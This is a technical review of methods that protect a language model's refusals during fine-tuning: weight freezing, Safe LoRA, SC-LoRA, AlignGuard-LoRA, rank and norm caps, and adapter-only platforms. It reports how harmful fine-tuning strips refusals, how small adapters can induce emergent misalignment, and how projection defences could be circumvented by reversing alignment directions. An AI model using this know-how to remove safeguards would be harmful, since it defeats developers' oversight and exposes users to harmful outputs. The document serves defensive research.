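The top directions accounted for more of the harmfulness than random ones did, but also for more of the mathematical performance. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions. In the reverse experiment, removing the top directions from the update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones did, and it hurt mathematical performance more.

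These directions might have been the wrong ones, so the study also compared whole updates. Its overlap score runs from 0, when the main directions of two updates have nothing in common, to 1, when they span the same subspace. Alignment training increases refusals and harmful training reduces them, so if safety had its own subspace, both updates should involve it. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would.

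This is good evidence against protecting safety by blocking a few main directions, as some limits on adapters try to do. It is weaker evidence against freezing, because the study examined the main directions of each matrix and did not test arbitrary sets of individual weights. Mathematics was also the only useful task in the weight experiments. The results do not contradict the finding that zeroing under 3% of weights can remove refusals, because the weights a behaviour needs may differ from those that later training changes.

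### How training can bend towards sensitive weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can damage refusals even if safety has its own directions in weight space and the user's task is unrelated to them, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

Let θ* be the released weights and g the gradient of the user's loss. If the training steps are very small, the weights move continuously according to

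dθ/dt = −g

Differentiating again gives the acceleration, (∇g)g, where the matrix ∇g describes how the gradient changes when the weights do. After a short time t, the total movement is therefore about

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g

Now keep only the part of this movement that lies in the sensitive directions. If the first gradient avoids those directions, the first term contributes nothing. Write γ for the size of the part of (∇g)g that lies in them. Then

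drift ≈ γt²/2

The theory assumes that the released model is already as safe as it can be, so any small movement in a sensitive direction makes it worse, and the damage grows with the square of the distance. If the curvature in those directions is at least λ, then

damage ≥ ½λ(γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Damage therefore grows as λγ²t⁴. Doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse.

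An example with two weights, u and s, shows where the acceleration comes from. Suppose refusals depend only on s, with damage 5s² (so λ = 10), and the user's loss is −u + 0.1us. Both weights start at 0, where the gradient is −1 for u and 0 for s, so at first only u moves. But the gradient for s is 0.1u, so s starts to move as u grows. At time 1, s is about −0.05 and the damage is 0.0125. At time 2, s is about −0.2 and the damage is 0.2, 16 times as much.

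Springer and colleagues call this degradation "structurally inevitable", but only when three conditions hold: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient nearly avoids them, and γ is not zero. Their experiments support the first condition. They also compared fine-tuning on seven datasets. A measure of overlap with the sensitive directions generally separated harmful from harmless training under full fine-tuning, with one clear exception, but did not do so under LoRA. They did not test the fourth-power law.

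The results also show that training on harmless data does not always weaken safety alignment. On the 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

### What an exact freeze prevents

The argument applies most directly to defences that remove the dangerous part of the first gradient and rely on later steps staying safe. An exact freeze, however, applies at every step. In the two-weight example, freezing s keeps it at 0 however long the user trains, so no damage occurs. If all the sensitive directions lay within the frozen weights, curvature could not cause any drift along them.

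A safety-sensitive direction can combine many weights, and freezing only some of them can make the damage from fine-tuning worse. Suppose refusals depend on the sum of two weights, s + u, and an ordinary training step would lower s by 0.1 and raise u by 0.1, leaving the sum unchanged. If the developer freezes s, only u moves, and the sum rises by 0.1. Freezing both weights would prevent this, but if a direction runs through millions of weights, freezing them all would leave the user little to train. The sensitive directions also change during training, because changes to the free weights alter the effect of the frozen ones.

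Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, address this by freezing combinations of weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, runs refusal examples through the model, records the inputs to each weight matrix W, and calculates the main directions of those inputs. These form the columns of a matrix U. The method then trains

W̃ = WU

in place of W. Since U only rotates the coordinates, multiplying by its transpose recovers the original matrix exactly. Each entry of W̃ combines a whole row of ordinary weights. WSR-Tune freezes the entries with the largest gradients on refusal examples and lets the user train the rest.

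After ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task, attacks on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B succeeded an average of 53.84% of the time across four ways of making harmful requests. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the ordinary weights reduced this rate to 33.95%, 21.44% and 18.43%, respectively. Freezing 10% of the rotated entries reduced it to 14.67%, which suggests that safety corresponds more closely to some combinations of weights than to individual weights.

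A second test makes the rotation look less important. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing selected ordinary weights reduced the attack success rate from 20.78% to 9.17%, while WSR-Tune reduced it to 6.90%. Ordinary freezing therefore achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement. Mathematics accuracy was 40.41% with ordinary freezing, 38.99% with WSR-Tune and 41.17% with unrestricted training. Freezing 1% of the rotated entries also worked as well as freezing 10%. That could mean that safety is concentrated in few combinations, or that the rotation helps for some other reason. Optimizers such as AdamW scale the step for each coordinate separately, so changing the coordinates alters training even when nothing is frozen.

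Under WSR-Tune, the frozen combinations of weights keep their values, but nearly every individual weight in the matrix can change. A developer would therefore have to check the combinations afterwards rather than the individual weights.

Kim and colleagues found much worse results for two methods based on the safety neurons Zhao had located. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success rates were about 55% with these methods, compared with 9.28% for unrestricted fine-tuning. The example of s and u shows how a partial freeze can backfire, but an effect this large is surprising. Each method had its own learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

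### Why the results differ

The amount of training explains much of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each kept the model the same and increased the number of examples, and in both cases the freeze helped with ten examples and failed by 50 at the latest. The scaling argument suggests why partial protection might fail quickly. For a fixed amount of damage, γ²t⁴ is constant, so the training time needed to cause that damage grows only as 1/√γ. Halving γ would cut the damage at any given time to a quarter, but the user would need only 41% more training to reach the original level.

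How much safety survives fine-tuning also depends on the kind of data. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mathematics dataset for three full passes, using one of the neuron methods that did badly elsewhere. The model still refused every plainly worded harmful request and failed only on requests rewritten to get past its refusals. In the test by Wei and colleagues, the same model answered 94% of harmful requests in normal use after training on 100 general instruction examples, even with nearly half its weights frozen. Training on varied instructions probably teaches a model to comply more generally than training on mathematics does.

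Fine-tuning on the same data can increase harmfulness much more in one model than in another. Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned two models on 100 mathematics problems. Harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B. A freeze tested only on the second model would look successful whichever parameters it covered. Comparisons with a random freeze, or with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere, are therefore useful.

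It is harder to judge which parameters to freeze. When fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, Zheng and colleagues preserved nearly all refusals by freezing six whole layers, while Wei and colleagues froze two-thirds of the weights and still had an attack success rate of 23%. Freezing whole layers near the input may work better than freezing scattered weights, but the two studies used different examples and training settings. Lee and colleagues froze a set of layers in Llama-3.1-8B that included the bottom six, and the model still lost its refusals within 25 harmful examples. A little more training would probably raise the 1.15% jailbreak rate too.

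## Limiting the size and direction of adapters

LoRA freezes every released weight, but this does not protect a model's refusals, because the adapter can cancel the frozen weights' effects. Researchers have therefore tried limiting the adapter. In their tests, these limits often preserved refusals, even when some of the training data was harmful. The number of weights in an adapter is a poor guide to how much the adapter can change the model.

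### What a developer can limit

Most software multiplies the LoRA change BA by a constant, so the matrix becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a scale that the user chooses before training. A developer could limit which matrices receive an adapter, the rank, the size of the change, or the directions in which it points.

The number of trainable weights depends on which matrices get adapters and on the adapters' rank. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attached rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers. Each matrix is 4096 by 4096, so the adapters had 32 × 2 × 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 4,194,304 trainable weights, about 0.06% of the model.

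The usual measure of the size of a weight change is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A change of (0.03, 0.04) has a norm of 0.05. Rank does not limit the norm, because a rank-1 change can contain numbers of any size. To cap the norm, the training software could shrink the change after any step that takes the norm over the limit. This would limit how far each adapted layer's output can move for a given input.

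There may be a natural threshold at which to cap the size of an adapter's change. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified model of attention and found signs that it shifts sharply from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the change grows. Experiments on real models followed the predicted trends, but a developer would still have to find the threshold for each model.

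### Projecting a finished adapter

Safe LoRA limits direction. It assumes that the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training shows which directions matter for safety. For each adapted matrix, it computes

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Meta publishes both a base version and a chat version of Llama 2, so anyone can calculate V without further training. The columns of V span a subspace, and the matrix

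Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects any update onto it. After the user has trained an adapter, Safe LoRA compares each update ΔW with its projection ĈΔW. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. If the score falls below a threshold, the projection replaces the update.

Take a layer with one input and two outputs, whose unaligned weights are (0.50, 0.20) and aligned weights (0.53, 0.24). Then V = (0.03, 0.04), and

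Ĉ = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose training produces the update (0.02, −0.01). Its projection is (0.0024, 0.0032) and the similarity is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA would use the projection, which is less than a fifth as long as the original update. An update of (0.02, 0.01) has a similarity of 0.89, so Safe LoRA would leave it alone.

When V is square and invertible, this formula makes Ĉ the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues adapted square matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat but still report a large benefit from the exact formula. Their difference matrices may have been close to singular, or rounding errors in the inverse may have affected the result.

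The main experiments use a faster approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes about 1/250 of the time to compute. It is not a true projection because it also rescales the update. In the example, it turns (0.02, −0.01) into (0.00012, 0.00016), one-twentieth of the exact projection. C multiplies each direction by a factor, and the factors add up to ‖V‖. For a matrix with 4096 outputs, the average factor therefore reaches 1 only if V has a norm of 4096. If the norm is much smaller, applying C nearly deletes the update.

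The results are strong, but deletion would produce some of the same results. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests whose answers contain no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

| Model and training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
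| Llama-2, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66 | 49.79 |
| Llama-2, 50,098 general instructions | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-3, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 20.61% | 10.30% | 49.37 | 49.04 |

The task score is a 1-to-10 rating of general chat quality in the first and third rows and a percentage measure of summary quality in the others. In the first test, Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix. The resulting model scored almost the same as the released one, which had an attack success rate of 3.03% and a chat rating of 6.31. The training data contained nothing useful to preserve, so discarding the adapter would have fully succeeded.

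In the more informative second test, Safe LoRA changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, and the model kept nearly all of its new skill at summarising. The harmful part of the update therefore seems to depend heavily on a few matrices. But the main comparisons do not include deleting those seven updates outright, so they do not show whether the projection's direction matters.

Restricting an update's direction may also fail to preserve alignment, because a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it. In the example, the update (−0.03, −0.04) would return the aligned weights to their unaligned values, yet its similarity score is 1, so the exact method would leave it unchanged. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the main alignment directions carry both harmful and useful learning supports this doubt. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the method works might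 be able to circumvent it.

### Choosing directions before training

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, try to point the adapter away from safety-related behaviour before training starts. They run 256 examples of the user's task through the model, along with 256 harmful questions paired with refusals, and record each layer's outputs. They then look for directions in which the task outputs are large and the refusal outputs are small. If Cov₊ and Cov₋ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of outputs, calculated without subtracting the mean, the method computes

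ΔCov = (1 − β)Cov₊ − βCov₋

and takes the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the refusals get. Suppose a layer has two output directions, with average squared outputs of 4 and 3 on the task and 5 and 1 on the refusals. At β = 0 the directions score 4 and 3, so a rank-1 adapter starts in the first. At β = 0.5 they score −0.5 and 1, so it starts in the second.

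The chosen directions form the columns of a matrix Q. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, but SC-LoRA starts with B = Q and A = QᵀW₀. To keep the model's behaviour the same at the start, it subtracts their product from the frozen matrix:

W_frozen = W₀ − QQᵀW₀

Before the user has trained anything, the frozen weights (W_frozen) already differ from the released ones (W₀). To check that they stayed fixed, a developer would have to compare the weights after training with W_frozen instead of W₀.

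Subspace-constrained LoRA (SC-LoRA) uses the subspace only as a starting point, so training can change B and move the update into other directions. Luo and colleagues say their method "does not strongly constrain the updates" and that preservation may weaken with longer or more complex training.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25,600 mathematics examples, replacing 1% of them with harmful ones. Another language model scored, from 1 to 5, the answers to 330 harmful questions. The harmfulness rate in the table is the share of answers that received the worst score.

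| Method | Learning rate | Harmfulness rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 23.94% | 41.47% |
| LoRA | 0.00002 | 1.21% | 31.69% |
| LoRA | 0.00005 | 23.64% | 37.68% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 41.52% | 41.93% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 0.00002 | 10.91% | 45.56% |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.9 | 0.00002 | 1.21% | 45.26% |

SC-LoRA with β = 0.9 learned the most mathematics of any method with such a low harmfulness rate. The released model's rate was also 1.21%, or 4 answers in 330. The differences were much smaller when the training data contained only harmless dialogue summaries, with 8 answers receiving the worst score after ordinary LoRA and none after SC-LoRA. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences may be noise.

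The three LoRA rows also show that harmfulness can vary widely among adapters of the same size. All three had 320 million trainable weights, but changing the learning rate raised the harmfulness rate from 1% to over 40%.

### Adding a penalty during training

AlignGuard-LoRA acts at every training step. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split each adapter update into a part that lies in sensitive directions and a part that does not. They find the directions with the Fisher information matrix,

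F = average of ggᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss on one example, written as a column. Its main eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss is most sensitive to a change in the weights. Training then minimises the task loss plus a penalty on movement in those directions. Further terms stabilise the rest of the update and discourage overlap between the two parts.

In the paper's two-weight example, the first weight has a sensitivity of 9 and the second a sensitivity of 1. The penalty on changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ is then

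9Δ₁² + Δ₂²

A change of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09 for the first weight but only 0.01 for the second. If moving the first weight reduces the task loss by g per unit, training will settle where gΔ₁ − 9Δ₁² is largest, at Δ₁ = g/18. The weight moves by about 0.06 when g is 1 and by 0.5 when g is 9. The penalty therefore discourages changes to a sensitive weight, but harmful examples can still change it if they make g large enough.

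It is also unclear whether the method protects the right directions. Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix using the task loss, so a large eigenvalue means that a direction matters for the user's task. They report that even small updates in these directions reduced refusals, which supports protecting them. But these directions may also be the most useful for learning the task.

AlignGuard-LoRA fine-tuned Llama 3 on ordinary language tasks, then tested it with DriftCheck, the paper's own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The method reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with standard methods, with little effect on task performance. However, it is sensitive to several settings, and calculating the full Fisher matrix is impractical for large models.

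### When each limit applies

| Method | When it acts | What it does | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LoRA | Once, before training | Chooses the adapter's starting directions | Whoever sets up the training |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | At every training step | Penalises movement in sensitive directions | Whoever runs the training |
| Safe LoRA | Once, after training | Replaces updates that score below a threshold | Whoever has the finished adapter |

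A company that hosts fine-tuning could impose all three, but someone who downloads the model can skip any of them. Safe LoRA is the easiest to enforce because it does not depend on how the user trained the adapter.

The test results cannot be used to rank the methods because the studies used different training data and measured safety differently. Safe LoRA was tested with training data made up entirely of harmful examples, SC-LoRA with data containing 1% harmful examples, and AlignGuard-LoRA with ordinary tasks.

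### How low ranks add up

A rank cap applies to each matrix separately, but a model passes its input through many matrices in turn. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how much the combined change can achieve. In their simplest case, the frozen model multiplies its input by L square matrices, and the user wants it to behave like a single target matrix. Let E be the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. Under mild conditions, adapters of rank R can match the target exactly if

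R ≥ rank(E)/L

If R is too small, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)-th largest singular value of E, so the ranks add up across layers.

Rank-1 adapters on two layers can together produce a change that a rank-1 adapter on one layer cannot. Suppose a model has two linear layers, each the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so it returns its input unchanged, and the target doubles the first number and triples the second. The difference between the target and the frozen model has rank 2, so no rank-1 adapter on one layer can produce it. But a rank-1 adapter on the first layer can double the first number, and another on the second layer can triple the second.

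Zeng and Lee extend the result to networks with nonlinear steps between layers. For these networks, the sufficient adapter rank is the frozen model's width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen model's depth. For example, a frozen network 1,000 units wide and 20 layers deep could reproduce any two-layer network of the same width using rank-100 adapters.

"The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" proves that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size can turn one transformer, the design behind current language models, into any other of the same size. With an embedding size of 4096, that rank is 2048, and an adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 2048 × 8192 = 16,777,216 weights, exactly as many as the matrix itself. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt a rank cap that allows only the small adapters people use. It also proves only that suitable adapters exist,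 not that training would find them.

### Large changes from small adapters

Changing one behaviour can take far fewer trainable weights than turning the model into an arbitrary other model. In Hsu and colleagues' baselines, using small adapters gave no protection against the removal of refusals. After training on the same 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 95.76% with adapters of about 4 million weights and 95.45% with full fine-tuning of all 6.7 billion.

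Smaller adapters can do more damage than larger ones. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, sampled 800 answers, and counted those that were coherent but seriously misaligned, for example by expressing a wish to harm people. The spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

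| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

The model's published dimensions imply that the rank-1 adapter has about 8.4 million weights, under 0.03% of the total. In a separate comparison on the same data, full fine-tuning produced only 0.34% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already has. A larger adapter would have room to learn the habit.

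This result comes from one training run at each rank, and the pattern did not appear in the 14-billion- or 7-billion-weight versions of the model. It also depended on the learning rate, and at the lowest one tested, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. Full fine-tuning is not generally safer either. When the training data contained openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers.

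Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The adapter had the lowest possible rank, but they set the scale α to 256, so the software multiplied its change to the weights by 256. They warn that such results can depend on superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The size and permanence of the effect are therefore uncertain, though a rank-1 adapter can clearly cause it.

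### Thirteen trainable numbers

Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has millions of weights in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each adapted matrix to

W' = W + US(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Zᵀ

Here U, S and Z come from a singular value decomposition of W and describe its main directions. The small matrices P₁, P₂, … contain fixed random numbers. The user trains only the multipliers v₁, v₂, …, and many weight matrices can share the same multipliers, so changing one multiplier can alter weights throughout the model.

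Training 13 multipliers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 multipliers raised it to 95%. These results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Training on worked solutions instead produced scores of only 83% and 84%.

The improvement depends on the baseline. In a second experiment on harder problems, Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, not 76%, and training 13 multipliers raised it only to 91.8%. The gains on harder tests were larger:

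| Weights trained | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 7,615,487,488 (all) | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the average gain from training the whole model. Llama models needed more. They barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500.

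Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. They think reinforcement learning works better than training on worked solutions because a reward conveys only whether an answer was right, whereas a worked solution also contains many irrelevant details that the model tries to learn.

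The experiments covered only mathematics, so they do not show that training only 13 parameters could remove refusals. But if the explanation is right, very small adapters should be good at bringing out behaviour a model is already capable of, which may well include complying with harmful requests.

### Whether adapters preserve more of the original model

There is also good evidence that LoRA usually disturbs a model's existing abilities less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, and tested abilities that the training did not target. On those abilities, a model trained on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code scored 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on programming instructions, it scored 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.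 The scores after mathematics training were almost the same for both methods, at 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full fine-tuning for plain text, and 0.567 and 0.559 for instructions.

Adapters forget less, possibly because they learn less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* with RoBERTa, a small language model. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, but it forgot more at high learning rates. Models trained with the scale α fixed at 8 also forgot much more than those with α set to twice the rank, although both did equally well on the new task.

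Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", prominent directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the original matrix's directions. These intruders appeared after LoRA training but almost never after full fine-tuning. In one Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Limiting an adapter's direction could therefore help preserve general abilities, whether or not it protects refusals.

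A penalty on the adapter can also help preserve a model's earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced these abilities. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for them recovered roughly 4 percentage points, but the model learned less or more slowly when the penalty was strong.

*The Fine-Tuning Trap* (Nair and Tao, 2026) makes the strongest recommendation to use adapters for safety. Nair and Tao fine-tuned five small models, with 135 million to about 2 billion weights, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning sometimes made the smaller models worse at mathematics. On problems like those in the training data, SmolLM2-360M scored 11.5% before fine-tuning, 9.2% after full fine-tuning and 14.8% after fine-tuning with LoRA. The largest model, Gemma-2B, did better with full fine-tuning than with LoRA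 on every test.

Nair and Tao also claim that full fine-tuning destroys safety alignment and that adapters preserve it. They call adapters "mandatory" for aligned small models in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. But they measured only mathematical accuracy and did not test refusals or harmful answers. Their evidence for the claim is accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 2.33% before training, 1.00% after LoRA and 0.00% after full fine-tuning. If the test used 300 problems, which would fit these percentages, the model got seven, three and none right. This is weak evidence even about arithmetic, and the score also fell by more than half after LoRA.

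Luo and colleagues compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning affect refusals. After training on harmless summaries, 8 of 330 answers received the worst score with LoRA, compared with 18 with full fine-tuning. After training on the partly harmful data, LoRA did less damage at a low learning rate but learned less mathematics. At the learning rate where it matched full fine-tuning in mathematics, it did more damage to refusals.

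### What a cap on trainable weights limits

A cap on trainable weights limits how much new information an adapter can store. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few for the vocabulary of a new language or a large collection of facts. But making a model comply with requests it used to refuse may take very little information, since the model can already write fluent answers. A cap tight enough to prevent someone from teaching the model Yoruba could therefore still allow them to remove its refusals.

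A rank cap has a similar weakness because it applies only to one round of training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Together, six rank-8 adapters can change a matrix by up to rank 48. In this experiment, models trained with LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned models did, and forgetting was greatest at the lowest ranks. A host that enforces a rank cap would have to count earlier rounds as well as the current one.

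Neither cap limits the size of the change. The norm of the change is at most (α/r) times the product of the norms of B and A, but ordinary training does not limit those two norms, so the model's distance from its original weights has no fixed limit. The inequality therefore does not support Nair and Tao's description of LoRA as keeping the model within a fixed distance of those weights. A developer who wants a fixed limit has to add a norm cap.

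An explicit norm cap would keep the weights near their released values, but those values may be close to unsafe ones. In the two-output example, alignment training moved the weights by 0.05, so an adapter with a norm cap of 0.05 could fully reverse that change. A cap of 0.03 would prevent a full reversal, but other unsafe weights might be closer, and some useful tasks might need a larger change. The developer would have to find a safe cap by training adapters up to the limit and testing the model's behavior.

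## Platforms that accept only an adapter or a separate module

A limit on an adapter binds an unwilling user only if someone else enforces it. One way is to let the user contribute only an adapter, while the developer either runs the training or controls the software that loads the result. Thinking Machines, Apple and Microsoft have built such platforms, mostly to save memory and computing time. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, has done something similar with much larger pieces of a model. The user then cannot change the shared weights, but the combined model may still behave differently.

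### Hosted training

Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, which lets users control almost everything about training except which weights are updated. According to Thinking Machines' *TINKER DOCUMENTATION*, the user writes a training loop on an ordinary computer and supplies the data and the loss function, and the company runs that exact computation on its own processors. Users can invent new training objectives, but the updates go into a LoRA adapter. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives Tinker's default rank as 32 and describes the base weights as frozen.

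Tinkex, an independent client for the service, copies the service's adapter settings. These are a rank, an optional random seed, and separate switches for the attention layers, the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), and the final layer, which scores possible next tokens. None of these settings makes a base weight trainable.

The choice of which layers users can adapt can restrict them more than the number of trainable weights suggests. Thinking Machines reports that adapters work best when applied to all of a model's weight matrices. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even when a higher rank gave them the same number of weights. A host might therefore limit what customers can teach a model more effectively by blocking adapters on the feed-forward layers than by lowering the rank.

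Few customers are likely to notice a limit at the default rank. The Virginia course notes cite a rule of thumb from Tinker's documentation that LoRA works well if the adapter has at least as many weights as the training answers have tokens. An adapter with three million weights at rank 1 has 96 million at rank 32, and most people who fine-tune a model have far fewer tokens of text than that.

OpenAI's service gave customers less control and did not document its training method. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* used it in 2025 to train two closed models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, and found that it offered fewer settings than open-source tools. The missing documentation does not affect enforcement, because OpenAI ran the optimizer whatever the method.

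### Apple's adapters, and their withdrawal

Apple left the training to app developers and controlled what their apps could load. In 2025 it opened the language model built into its phones, tablets and computers, which has about three billion weights, to other companies' apps through the Foundation Models framework. Apple (2025) offered a toolkit for training rank-32 adapters to developers who needed to teach the model new skills.

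Adapters suit this model for two practical reasons. Apple compresses most of the model to two bits per weight, and a two-bit weight has only four possible values, so it can't change by the small amounts that fine-tuning requires. One copy of the model also serves every app on the device, so if one app changed the weights, it would change them for all the others.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page offers a toolkit with training code and a copy of the model for the developer's own machine. Developers may rewrite the training code, so Apple does not control the optimizer. A developer could unfreeze the copy and train every weight, but the framework provides no way to install the altered model on a customer's phone. The operating system loads only the adapter package and attaches it to the base model already on the device. Apple tells developers not to modify the code that produces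 this package, because its format must match the system model exactly.

Apple says the adapter's matrices are spread through the network, but doesn't list the layers. It also says an adapter is about 160 megabytes. At 16 bits per weight, that would be about 80 million weights, under 3% of the model. Apple suggests at least 5,000 examples for a complex task. By the Tinker rule of thumb, that many examples would use up the adapter's capacity only if the answers averaged 16,000 tokens each.

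Developers can also retrain a small "draft model", which predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. This gives developers control of a second set of weights. Since the main model's check determines which predicted tokens are kept, the draft model should affect the speed of the answers but not their content.

Anyone who joined Apple's developer programme and accepted the toolkit's terms could train an adapter and test it locally. To release an app that used an adapter, the account holder had to request an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a particular app or developer.

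The operating system also checked that the adapter matched the installed model. An adapter is a set of corrections to a model's weights, so it works as intended only with the model it was trained on. If a weight is 2 and the adapter subtracts 0.5, the result is 1.5. If an update changes the weight to 1, the same adapter produces 0.5, which nobody has tested. Apple therefore tied each adapter to one version of the base model. An app without a compatible adapter would run into an error, according to *Foundation Models Custom Adapters*, a developer guide that quotes Apple's documentation.

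Posts on Apple's developer forums in August 2025 describe how a test version of the system made this check. The export script added a fixed string to the adapter's description to identify the base model. The operating system compared it with the string for its own model and refused to load the adapter if the two differed. This would catch an out-of-date adapter but would not establish how a developer had trained it, since the string was the same for every adapter from that toolkit and the developer's own copy of the script inserted it.

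*Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, a troubleshooting guide, lists other reasons an adapter may fail to load, such as a hyphen in its name or a corrupted file. None of these errors depends on how the adapter changes the model's behavior.

Apple has since dropped the scheme. According to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, apparently from Apple staff, Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, the 2026 version of its operating systems. Apple lists toolkit version 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with OS 27 and later. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* reference no longer includes an option to create a model with an adapter.

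The reply gave no reason, but the link to model versions was a burden. Apple's reference lists three versions of the model so far: one for OS 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Under the one-version rule, each change should have required a new adapter, with fresh training and testing. (Apple lists toolkit 26.0.0 as compatible with OS 26 in general, so it is unclear how adapters fared when the model changed in 26.4.)

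Apple's own weights are still fixed, but developers who want a customised model can now connect a different one. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, the framework works with any language model whose provider follows Apple's protocol, including cloud models such as Claude and Gemini. In principle, an app maker could fine-tune every weight of an open-weight model and connect it the same way.

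### Microsoft's Phi Silica

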